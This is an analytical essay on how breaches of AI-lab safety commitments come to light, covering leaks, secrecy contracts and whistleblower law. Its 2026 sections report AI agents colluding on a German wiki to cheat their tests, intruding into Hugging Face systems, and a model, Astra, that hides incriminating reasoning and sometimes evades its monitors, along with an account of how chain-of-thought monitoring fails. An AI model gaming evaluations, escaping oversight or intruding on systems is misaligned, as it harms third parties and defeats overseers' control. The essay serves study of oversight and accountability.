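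Kokotajlo was a single named source, and he was repeating what others had told him about the missing approval. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied the story. He said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first real release in early 2023. The NZ Herald carried Roose's article with this denial. After publication, Microsoft looked into the matter again and reversed its position. In a second statement, preserved in a blogger's repost of the updated article (JL, 2024), Shaw said that Bing had run "a small flight" (a limited trial) that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later.

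This is an uncomfortable precedent for a rival lab. The former employee's second-hand account was right, but on the day the story appeared, readers might reasonably have believed the categorical denial from one of the world's largest companies. An uninformed denial sounds just as firm as a lie, and Shaw's phrase "after more research" suggests that the spokesman may not have known the facts.

In a public Microsoft forum thread from 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained that a new chat mode in Bing was rude and had told them "I am perfect and superior" (Willison, 2023, *Items tagged bing*). Hardly anyone noticed until February 2023, when Microsoft had opened the new Bing to a limited set of users and the chatbot told Roose that it loved him. Critics then looked for earlier signs and found the Indian posts, as Al-Sibai describes in *Microsoft Seems To Have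 Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*. Fortune (2023) reported the posts the same month.

Microsoft's statements at that stage suggested the chatbot had not used GPT-4. A Microsoft executive tweeted that it had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", and later conceded that his team had missed some cases. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4, but according to GeekWire the confirmation covered only the preceding five weeks. Later that year the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against putting the early model into Bing. Digital Trends summarised the story in *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. This leak concerned the same chatbot's bizarre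 answers.

Outsiders knew within about three months that Microsoft had tested a chatbot in India, but it took more than eighteen months from the forum thread for them to learn which model it used and that the safety board had not reviewed it. Only an insider can know that an approval is missing, even when users notice strange behaviour. Microsoft suffered no known penalty when these details became public.

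OpenAI's own directors may not have known about the Indian test either, though they, unlike a rival lab, are entitled to such information. Windows Central relays an allegation, which OpenAI's lead counsel disputes, that Altman attended a meeting without telling the others present about the test. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Natasha McCauley, a director who left after Altman's return, testified in 2026 that the board had come to doubt whether it could trust what he told it.

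### One week to test GPT-4o

In July 2023 OpenAI and other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". The testing commitment set no minimum length for the tests. OpenAI later added its own preparedness framework for catastrophic risks, such as AI helping people build biological weapons. Under the framework, the company would use expert human evaluators and, if the risks seemed high enough, outside auditors.

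GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was OpenAI's first big occasion to apply the framework. On 12 July the Washington Post, citing three anonymous sources, reported that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet the launch date. One source said that OpenAI had sent out launch party invitations before anyone knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

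A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave the reporters OpenAI's side. He confirmed that the evaluations took place within a single week and called the timing "squeezed", but said the week was enough. He had anticipated the problem in April and agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. His team had also held dry runs, booked evaluators in several cities and warned the advisory group that reviews the results that it would have little time.

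An OpenAI spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the launch had been stressful but the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". The two sides therefore agreed on what happened, and the report described it accurately. They disagreed about whether a hurried week of testing fulfils a promise to test, which the wording of the promise doesn't settle. Even the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass. This is the weakest case of a broken commitment among the three episodes, and it became public soonest, sixty days after the launch.

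Even sixty days was too late to affect the release. The five senators cited the article when they asked OpenAI about independent testing before release, and the company made a second promise, no more exact than the first, to allow more time in future. According to Storyboard18, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that eight people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had recently given its testers only a few days.

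### Whether a rival could have known sooner

There is no public evidence that any rival lab learned of these facts before newspapers reported them, though a lab that did would probably have kept quiet.

Rival labs had different chances to hear about each case before it became public. Kahn counted at least six safety researchers, besides Leike and Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in the months before his article. Any of them might have mentioned the shortage of chips to friends at Anthropic or DeepMind, and so might a member of the team who was interviewing for another job. But a larger group left after the resignations of May. Fortune (2024) lists eight of them, including the co-founder John Schulman. Leike could brief Anthropic as a colleague only after he had complained in public. Someone at a rival lab who read the Indian forum posts in November 2022 could perhaps have guessed that Microsoft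 had a powerful new model, but the posts didn't mention a safety board. The outside evaluators of GPT-4o knew when they had been booked and for how long. If some of them also worked for other labs, word of a rushed week could have spread before the launch, though this is speculation.

Rivals also had little reason to look for broken promises, since none of them was holding back a model or a training run in return for OpenAI's promises. Under a joint limit, rivals would search harder, but a lab under suspicion would also hide violations more carefully than OpenAI did in 2023, when it let 25 people know that their requests had been refused.

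### The breaches nobody reported

The three lapses began in late 2022, the second half of 2023 and spring 2024, but the public learned of all of them within eight weeks, between 17 May and 12 July 2024. The timing of the disclosures seems to have depended less on the lapses themselves than on the mood at OpenAI, where two leaders had just resigned and staff were angry about exit agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Without that dispute, the Indian test might have stayed secret for much longer, or for good.

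For the same reason, the share of breaches that comes to light cannot be determined from these cases. Three lapses would be publicly known whether OpenAI had three and all of them leaked, or had thirty and twenty-seven stayed hidden. Counting more exposed cases does not help, because the number of unreported ones would still be unknown.

Another allegation from the same period came from Murati. She said under oath, in a deposition played in court in May 2026, that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether what he told her was true, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). At the same trial, a lawyer for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI over its turn to profit, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, without a safety review. The jury rejected Musk's suit that month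 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Murati had by then been running a rival lab, Thinking Machines, for more than a year, so at least one competitor's chief executive knew of the episode at first hand. It took a subpoena in someone else's lawsuit to get her account on the record, which shows how much disclosure can depend on chance.

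## One disclosure that leaked and one that did not: OpenAI in 2026

On 1 September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its next model, GPT-6 Astra, with a technique that could make AI systems harder to monitor. OpenAI released Astra two days later. The next day, Reuters reported that OpenAI's AI agents had taken over a German website in May and June, and that some employees had known about it for weeks. Someone with inside knowledge had told a reporter about the technique, but the takeover came to light only because independent researchers uncovered it.

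### What a model writes down and what it doesn't

A language model can do only so much thinking in a single step. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that models get round this limit by writing an intermediate result on a scratchpad, reading it back in and carrying on from there. These notes, called the model's chain of thought, are mostly in ordinary language, so a person, or more often a second AI system, can monitor them for signs of trouble. For example, if a model that has to make a program pass its tests writes that deleting the tests would be quicker, the monitor can flag this. The notes are a useful but incomplete record of what happens inside the model.

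Recurrent depth lets a model do more computation before it writes each piece of text. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, data passes once through a stack of distinct layers to produce each piece. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes the looped version, in which the model sends its intermediate results through one block of layers several times. A model with 20 ordinary layers and a block of ten that it runs three times does 50 layers' worth of work for each piece of text, although it has only 30 layers. The repeated passes leave no readable record of the model's reasoning, and researchers call reasoning in this form "neuralese".

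Labs have good commercial reasons to use loops. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers performed as well as ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Loops would also leave less written reasoning for competitors to copy when training their own models.

### A red line that no lab had signed

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards organisation, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Marcus (2026) used the same word in *Red Alert* and pointed to a 2025 paper.

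In that paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere described monitoring models' notes as a valuable but fragile opportunity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one of them. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), they asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer could do all of this and still choose a looped design. The researchers also wrote as individuals, not necessarily for their employers, so Pachocki's name on the paper did not bind OpenAI.

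People still had reason to think there was a line. According to The Information, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* cited the same work on hidden reasoning that Astra's design resembles. In a talk that November, one of the paper's lead authors called a move to architectures with hidden reasoning probably the most worrying prospect.

OpenAI's own statements came closer to a promise, but they mostly concerned things other than loops. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, acknowledged a worry that changes in training or continued scaling could damage monitorability. OpenAI also had a policy of trying not to grade models' notes during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. A model rewarded for its notes may learn to write innocent-looking ones. The company admitted to some accidental lapses but kept the policy,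 which doesn't address loops.

OpenAI made a more general commitment in Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. The company said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* points out that OpenAI did not explain how it might define the limit. OpenAI also published the commitment on the day it released Astra, too late for anyone to have checked the model's design against it.

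European rules come closer to a binding obligation. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's evaluations and safeguards by the time the model reaches the market. This duty to inform a regulator doesn't limit how a lab designs its models or give rival labs a copy of the report.

The labs themselves had begun work on shared commitments but had not finished it. The best account of this work is *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed about a month after the leak. They wrote that Mikita Balesni had been leading cross-company work on commitments to prevent a loss of monitorability, had discussed it with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported it. Tomek Korbak's public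 reaction to the leak suggests that the labs had not agreed on anything. He wrote that he would "love frontier labs to coordinate on a commitment" never to train an unmonitorable model at frontier scale.

OpenAI therefore had no commitment to its rivals that it could break. Astra is still a useful test, because the labs were trying to agree on limits on this kind of design.

They would have had to decide where to set the limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had revealed the Indian test of GPT-4, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard and said it would need "thoughtful technical specifications". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a technical review of the leak, shows how much two specifications could differ. The researcher Fabien Roger once proposed counting a model as reliant on text unless it could perform more than 100,000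 operations in a row without writing anything readable. GPT-3, from 2020, performs about 400 per step, so it could loop 250 times and still meet that standard. Geoffrey Irving, another researcher, objects that a limit on hidden steps has to be very low to achieve much. Astra would breach a rule against any looping, but it would almost certainly be far below Roger's threshold, and if that were the standard, an insider who leaked its design would be raising a false alarm.

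### How well the report held up

The Information relied on one anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development". *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the model's release, quotes several caveats from the reporter, Amir Efrati. He wrote that the loss of visible reasoning "isn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra" and that people worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further. He also wrote that OpenAI was limiting its use of the technique to keep the model's notes readable.

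Pachocki replied about four hours later that he wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorability "kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth, and when Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company pointed back to Pachocki's post. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited the use of looping, which is close to a confirmation. Yet *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra on 5 December as "reportedly" a looped transformer, citing The Information's article.

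As far as outsiders can tell, the article was right, and Pachocki's word "confused" fits the reaction better than it fits the article. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project first wrote "Very bad if true", then called Pachocki's clarification "great news" because the increase in hidden reasoning seemed minor. Some retellings still made stronger claims than the article. Three days after the leak, and well after Pachocki's reply, *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) said that Astra did more of its thinking beyond human oversight. A rival lab that relied on such retellings would have thought OpenAI had gone further than it had.

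Pachocki's figure is only partly reassuring. According to the technical review, a 32-layer model that loops twice is not inherently harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that doesn't loop, and the reviewer guesses that Astra loops three or four times. But hidden ability may grow much faster than depth. The review cites experiments on openly available models in which about 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of problem a model could solve without notes. If loops worked as well as new layers, a model twice as deep as GPT-4 could solve problems about six times as long without notes. The reviewer expects loops to work less well than that and is not very confident in the 1.3 figure.

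Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, had a different worry. OpenAI might have trained Astra to use many loops and set the number low for the release, leaving itself able to raise it when competition demanded. Pachocki's statement would be true either way. It isn't clear that more loops would help. One small experimental model from 2025 trained with up to 32 loops and ran with 64, but the largest looped model described in published research uses only two. A rival lab could not have settled the matter from Pachocki's post and would have had to decide whether to trust him.

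It would also have been late, because OpenAI must have settled on the design before training the model, and people inside had probably known for months when The Information published. If an agreement had forbidden loops, the other labs would have learned of the breach two days before the finished model's release. Some of their staff may have heard earlier, since Efrati wrote that the technique had caused concern "across the industry", but they may have heard of it only when he asked them for comment. Such rumours can also go unresolved for a long time. A reader of the technical review remembered similar speculation in the spring about Anthropic's Mythos model and asked whether anyone had ever refuted it.

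### What OpenAI published itself

On the day of the release, OpenAI disclosed the effect that the article had warned about, and in stronger terms. The company acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its notes and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The overview does not mention recurrent depth.

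According to The Stack, OpenAI was confident that changes in architecture had not caused the decline. Korbak attributed it to a jump in the model's intelligence. Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring was "progressively diminishing". His reasons were that models now mix their reasoning with conversation and tool use, much of which OpenAI has to supervise, that they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that they can do more without writing anything down. He did not include architecture among the causes. *Astra is hard to monitor* is sceptical, because the decline looks too large for a gain in capability alone, and treats the loops as one possible cause among several.

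OpenAI returned to the subject on 10 November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Researchers including Pachocki found that "some architectural changes" improve a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps, as does better text prediction in early training. They expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. This is in slight tension with OpenAI's September assurances but does not contradict them, since recurrent depth could matter in general and still have made little difference in Astra. The study's summary mentions neither Astra nor recurrent depth.

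OpenAI told the public about the decline in monitorability, but the design choice came out through a leak. How much a rival needed the leak would depend on what the labs had agreed to. If they had promised to keep monitorability above a certain score, OpenAI's own documents would have given rivals most of what they needed, provided they trusted its tests. If they had promised to avoid certain architectures, rivals would have had only one anonymous source and a reply that neither confirmed nor denied the main point.

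### Whether the leak hurt the talks between labs

Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they were not the source and don't know who was. They argue that they had no reason to leak because the article "undermined our own work on cross-company limits". They don't explain how it did so, and they had a personal interest in making the claim, since it supports their denial. But few people were better placed to see how the leak affected the cross-company talks.

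The article could have done harm in at least two ways. Other labs may have become less willing to accept a limit from a company that seemed to have finished its own looped model first. Academics had studied looped transformers since 2023, but the news that OpenAI had found them worth using in its best model may also have encouraged others to try them. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made a broader version of this second argument. He would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said that public disclosures of training methods spread frontier capabilities and that only an extraordinary public interest could justify them.

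Other reactions suggest that the leak could have helped. Within days, Adler, Kokotajlo, Korbak and Jasmine Wang had all publicly called for a shared standard or commitment, which had until then been discussed in private. Their colleague Micah Carroll wrote that agreeing on shared bounds should be in everyone's interest, and that a race started by a false belief about OpenAI would be "incredibly stupid". Public pressure may be more effective than private negotiations, or it may make executives defensive. Not everyone wanted the limit. Achiam thought it was a mistake to base safety on something as fragile as readable notes.

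The labs do not seem to have agreed on a standard since then. In December, draganover was still asking them to publish basic figures on how much their models can do without notes, which only OpenAI had done. By then OpenAI had dismissed the researcher who led the cross-company work, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the leak from that of losing him.

### The German wiki

The second episode concerns DseWiki, a largely dormant German website about programming. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents used the site to exchange tips on cheating in tests the company was giving them. The episode resembled an incident that OpenAI had already disclosed in July, in which other agents coordinated during a test and then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

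| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI's agents make more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki |
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face intrusion |
| After the July disclosure | Two members of Congress ask OpenAI whether it knows of similar cases |
| Late August | Independent researchers find the edits |
| 4 September | Reuters publishes the story, and OpenAI says it is investigating |
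| By 7 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident, and the European Commission confirms that it has received a report |
| About 1 October | OpenAI announces that it has alerted more than 100 organisations to misconduct by its agents |

*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) is the source for the number of edits. All of the edits were on a public website, but outsiders apparently did not notice them until late August. The public therefore learned of the incident about four months after it began and two months after it ended.

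How long OpenAI had known is less clear. On 4 September, *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the company was investigating after the researchers disclosed their findings, which could suggest that it had not known before. But unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the swarm for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. A month later, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had reportedly known for months. OpenAI has not given a date. It denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but as Nolan describes the two accounts, that denial does not address the complaint about executives.

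OpenAI said that it regarded the wiki as another case of misalignment, similar to ones it had already made public, and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. The second claim is largely true. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover it. The first claim is a weaker defense, because anyone judging how well OpenAI controls its agents would want to know whether they had got out of control once or twice, even if the two cases were much alike. Congressman Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked that question after the Hugging Face intrusion, and that OpenAI had refused to answer. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting incidents, and Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) described the company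 as admitting that its reporting needed to improve.

The European Commission may have known about the incident before the public did. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must report serious incidents with the most powerful models within 15 days, and the most serious within two. The Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report. If OpenAI filed on time, the Commission could have had the information for weeks while every rival lab was unaware of it.

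The Hugging Face intrusion came out sooner, and OpenAI announced it itself, possibly because the intrusion involved another company's systems and that company was free to speak. The dormant website, by contrast, had no security team to notice the intruders or complain about them. Once the July incident was public, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated it, relying heavily on the agents' chains of thought, and published their findings in late August. The Astra leak alarmed Greenblatt, who led Redwood's investigation, because investigators will find it harder to work out what future agents did if those agents reason without a written chain of thought.

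### Why only one of them leaked

Insiders knew both facts. One person, probably an insider, described Astra's design to a reporter before OpenAI had published anything about it. The employees who talked to Reuters about the wiki appear to have confirmed a story that outside researchers had already found, and nothing suggests that any of them had gone to the press earlier. They said the reason was pressure from executives. Their account, given anonymously to one news agency, is the only direct evidence on the question.

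Pressure probably doesn't fully explain why the design of OpenAI's best model leaked and the neglected website did not. The design of a lab's best model is one of its most valuable trade secrets, so OpenAI had more reason to guard it, and whoever revealed it probably took a greater legal risk than an employee would have taken by mentioning the website.

The other explanations are conjecture. Employees who disliked Astra's design could compare it with a published paper that had their own chief scientist's name on it. Employees who knew about the wiki had nothing similar, because no standard specified when a company should disclose an incident, and they could have accepted the company's view that it was nothing new. Timing may also have mattered, since somebody who leaked the design before the release might have hoped to influence how OpenAI used it, whereas the agents had already left the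 wiki by the end of June. Reporters must also have been asking their contacts about Astra in the last days before its launch, and would not have thought to ask about a German programming site. The source may not have cared about safety at all. Efrati's article also described an innovative technique that had improved the model's performance, and people in the industry gossip about such things.

The number of people who knew each secret is also unknown. If fifty people knew the design and five knew about the wiki, that alone could explain why only one leaked.

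The employees were willing to talk once the researchers had found the edits, which fits the pattern of 2024, when several accounts of OpenAI's lapses appeared soon after two leaders resigned. Someone who confirms a story that is already coming out takes less risk than someone who starts it, and is harder to identify. If most insiders wait for a story to start coming out before they talk, a secret that leaves no trace outside the company could last much longer than we would expect from the number of people who know it.

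OpenAI's announcement about the 100 organisations is rare evidence of how much can stay hidden. Nolan reports that one case involved the Australian government, which the agents had targeted for the second time. Some of the cases may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have found many of them only by searching old records after the wiki story, in which case employees had nothing to leak. But if staff knew about even a quarter of the cases, they kept quiet about some 25 incidents.

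A rival lab could have found the wiki edits the same way the researchers did, without help from inside OpenAI. But the loops in Astra left no trace on the public internet before the release, so a rival could not have found them that way. A breach of a waiting period would probably leave no trace there either.

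## Contracts that stop staff from speaking

An OpenAI employee who wanted to tell the public about the Indian test of GPT-4, or about the agents on the German wiki, had to consider the agreements they had signed. A confidentiality agreement covers unpublished facts, even flattering ones, and a non-disparagement clause covers criticism even when it reveals nothing unpublished.

Suppose an engineer has left a lab that secretly skipped a promised test of whether its new model could help people make biological weapons. The two contracts would treat her statements differently.

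| What she might say | Confidentiality agreement | Non-disparagement clause |
|---|---|---|
| "The lab skipped the bioweapons test." | Forbids it | Probably forbids it, since it harms the lab's reputation |
| "The lab is careless." | Allows it | Forbids it |
| "The lab ran a different test in March, and the model passed." | Forbids it if the lab hasn't published the result | Allows it |
| "The lab's published safety report is thin." | Allows it | Forbids it |

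A rival needs to know that the lab skipped the test, but both contracts stop the engineer from saying so. If the lab removed only the non-disparagement clause, the engineer could publicly call the lab careless, but that would be of little use to a rival. Most of the public anger in 2024 and 2026 was about bans on criticism, and the labs have made most of their concessions on those bans.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

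In May 2024, the week Jan Leike resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, in a passage that Willison reproduces, that OpenAI's agreement for departing staff banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. It also banned them from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. For many people this was probably worth millions of dollars.

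*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces some of the agreement's wording. The employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. "Derogatory" can cover a true statement, and third parties include a new colleague at Anthropic as well as a reporter. A person who broke these terms or the confidentiality terms would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur".

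The threat to equity worked in two steps. When employees accepted their equity, the terms required them to sign a "general release" on leaving, which is normally a document giving up any legal claims against the company. They found out only when they left that OpenAI's version also contained the lifetime ban. Piper later reported that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign and had warned that those who refused might be shut out of the share sales it organised. These sales were the main way to turn a stake in a private company into cash.

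Companies often ask employees to promise not to criticise them in return for severance pay. Severance is extra money that the employee can turn down, whereas OpenAI threatened to take back pay that people had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later revealed the Indian test, refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He believed he was giving up equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he and his family owned. Because he had not signed, he was free to describe the agreement, while people who had signed risked losing their shares if they mentioned it.

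After Piper's first article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed by the provision and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. On 23 May, within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. They still had to keep OpenAI's secrets.

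The agreements show how long many people can keep a secret. OpenAI had used them for years, and everyone who left with equity had seen one. Former employees who had joined rival labs knew about them too, so some people at those labs may have known long before the public did. Piper's account was accurate on every important point, and OpenAI did not dispute its description of the terms.

Anthropic had a milder version of these contracts. In the summer of 2024, a co-founder acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and into some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, that it had begun removing them in June, and that anyone who had signed them was free to say so.

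### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees complained about confidentiality agreements in a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked the companies to accept four principles. A company would not ban criticism over risks or punish it by withholding vested equity. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation. It would support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

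OpenAI had conceded most of the first principle before the letter appeared. The last principle goes much further, because it would let our engineer say publicly that the lab skipped the test. The signatories softened it by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. That would make sense for a general worry about safety, but if a lab had broken a three-month pause, an internal process could easily take up the whole three months.

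In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up government rewards for whistleblowing. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures. The complaint was about access to regulators, so even complete success would not have allowed staff to talk to a rival lab.

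### The lifetime ban at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, as Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She then gave interviews, although her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, writes that Liguori had always been prepared to lose her job but thought that "being sued by Google is different".

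Much of what Liguori criticised was already in the newspapers, and her own project had nothing to do with weapons, so the non-disparagement clause was a bigger obstacle for her than any duty to keep secrets. For a DeepMind engineer who had seen a forbidden training run, the duty to keep secrets would be the bigger obstacle.

Her colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Wilkins (2026) says in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many had signed them as a condition of employment, and that dozens joined an internal discussion where some referred to Orwell's *1984*. The Washington Post published the story on 3 November after examining a contract and interviewing two current employees. *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026) summarises the Post's findings. The ban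 applies to some London-based staff and continues after they leave. Google has not disclosed how many people have signed contracts containing it.

That week a Google executive told staff in Britain that the company does not enforce the restriction against people who have left. A spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its contracts for new employees and had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google removed the part that kept the ban in force after employees left. If so, new employees are still barred from criticising the company in public while they work there.

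Employees want Google to delete the clause from contracts they have already signed. An amendment would protect them better than an executive's assurance. English courts can hold a company to a clear promise not to use a contractual right if someone has relied on that promise, but the company can often withdraw it by giving fair notice. A former employee who criticises Google this winter is probably safe, but would have less to rely on after waiting until 2030. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that the company was looking to amend the old contracts retroactively.

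Liguori told Steinhorn that she had done some research and found no other frontier lab with such a restrictive clause. That may be true in late 2026, now that OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped theirs. But OpenAI's agreement before May 2024 was harsher because it put people's savings at risk.

The dispute has become linked to a campaign for a union, which began earlier and is mainly about military work. Fortune (2026) reported in May that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind who voted had backed it. On 12 November that union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of staff covered at about 1,000, and Steinhorn puts it at 1,200. As of 1 December the ballot had not been held. A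 union victory might not remove the clause. DeepMind argues that staff may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and British law does limit compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays. Google could therefore probably refuse to discuss the clause, though it might find that hard in practice with a union that had just won a vote.

### What American and British law will not enforce

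American courts will generally enforce a promise of silence if the employee received something in return, but federal and state law make several exceptions. The SEC forbids anyone to impede reports of possible breaches of securities law, whatever the contract says. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 for making departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. A 2016 trade-secrets law also lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

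Federal labour law also guarantees employees the right to talk about their pay and working conditions, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers, but the constitutional right to free speech does not protect private employees in the workplace. In a 2021 settlement, Google promised not to silence workers who discussed their pay, according to The Star's *Google promises not to muzzle staff on pay, settling labour case* (2021). It later agreed to stop enforcing overly broad limits on what staff could say about its antitrust case, PYMNTS reported. In another suit, a Google employee argued that the company's confidentiality agreement was so broad that he could not describe his job to other employers. About five years after the suit began, a California judge agreed that such agreements were too broad, according to the newsletter C_NCENTRATE.

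California protects more speech than federal law does. It bars non-disparagement terms that stop people from disclosing unlawful acts at work. Since January 2026 it has also barred frontier labs from using contracts that prevent certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers who could act on them. None of these American rules clearly allows an employee to tell a rival or a reporter that a lab has broken a voluntary promise, for example by skipping a promised test, which is often legal.

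In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrong, such as a crime, a danger to health or safety, or a breach of a legal obligation. The conditions are fairly easy to meet when the worker reports to the employer or the right regulator. They are much stricter for disclosures to a newspaper or a competitor, which must also be reasonable in all the circumstances.

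The statute protects disclosures of information, not bare opinion. In an employment tribunal judge's example, a nurse who says that nobody has cleaned the hospital's wards for two weeks is giving information, but one who says only that the hospital is breaking health and safety rules is making an allegation. Later judges have warned against drawing the line too rigidly. Still, a DeepMind engineer in London might be protected for saying that Google skipped a bioweapons test, but almost certainly not for saying only that Google is careless.

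British courts have accepted that breaking a contract can count as breaching a "legal obligation". If two labs agreed to a safety pause in a binding contract, an employee in London who reported a secret breach would therefore have a much stronger claim that no confidentiality agreement could stop her. If the labs had only announced the pause on their websites, she would have to argue that the breach endangered people.

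### Why people obey clauses that courts would not enforce

One former OpenAI employee who had signed the exit agreement later said that, according to legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. A lawyer who followed the press reports argued that OpenAI could not impose a lifetime ban on people who had agreed only to sign a general release. Neither argument came before a court, because OpenAI dropped the ban without having sued anyone under it.

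A company benefits from such a clause even if it never goes to court. For a former employee with $1.7 million of vested equity, like Kokotajlo, even a 5% chance of losing it by speaking out means an expected loss of $85,000, before legal fees, while almost all the benefit would go to other people. The employee can find out for certain whether the clause is valid only by breaking it. A DeepMind employee quoted by Wilkins said of an unenforceable clause that "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

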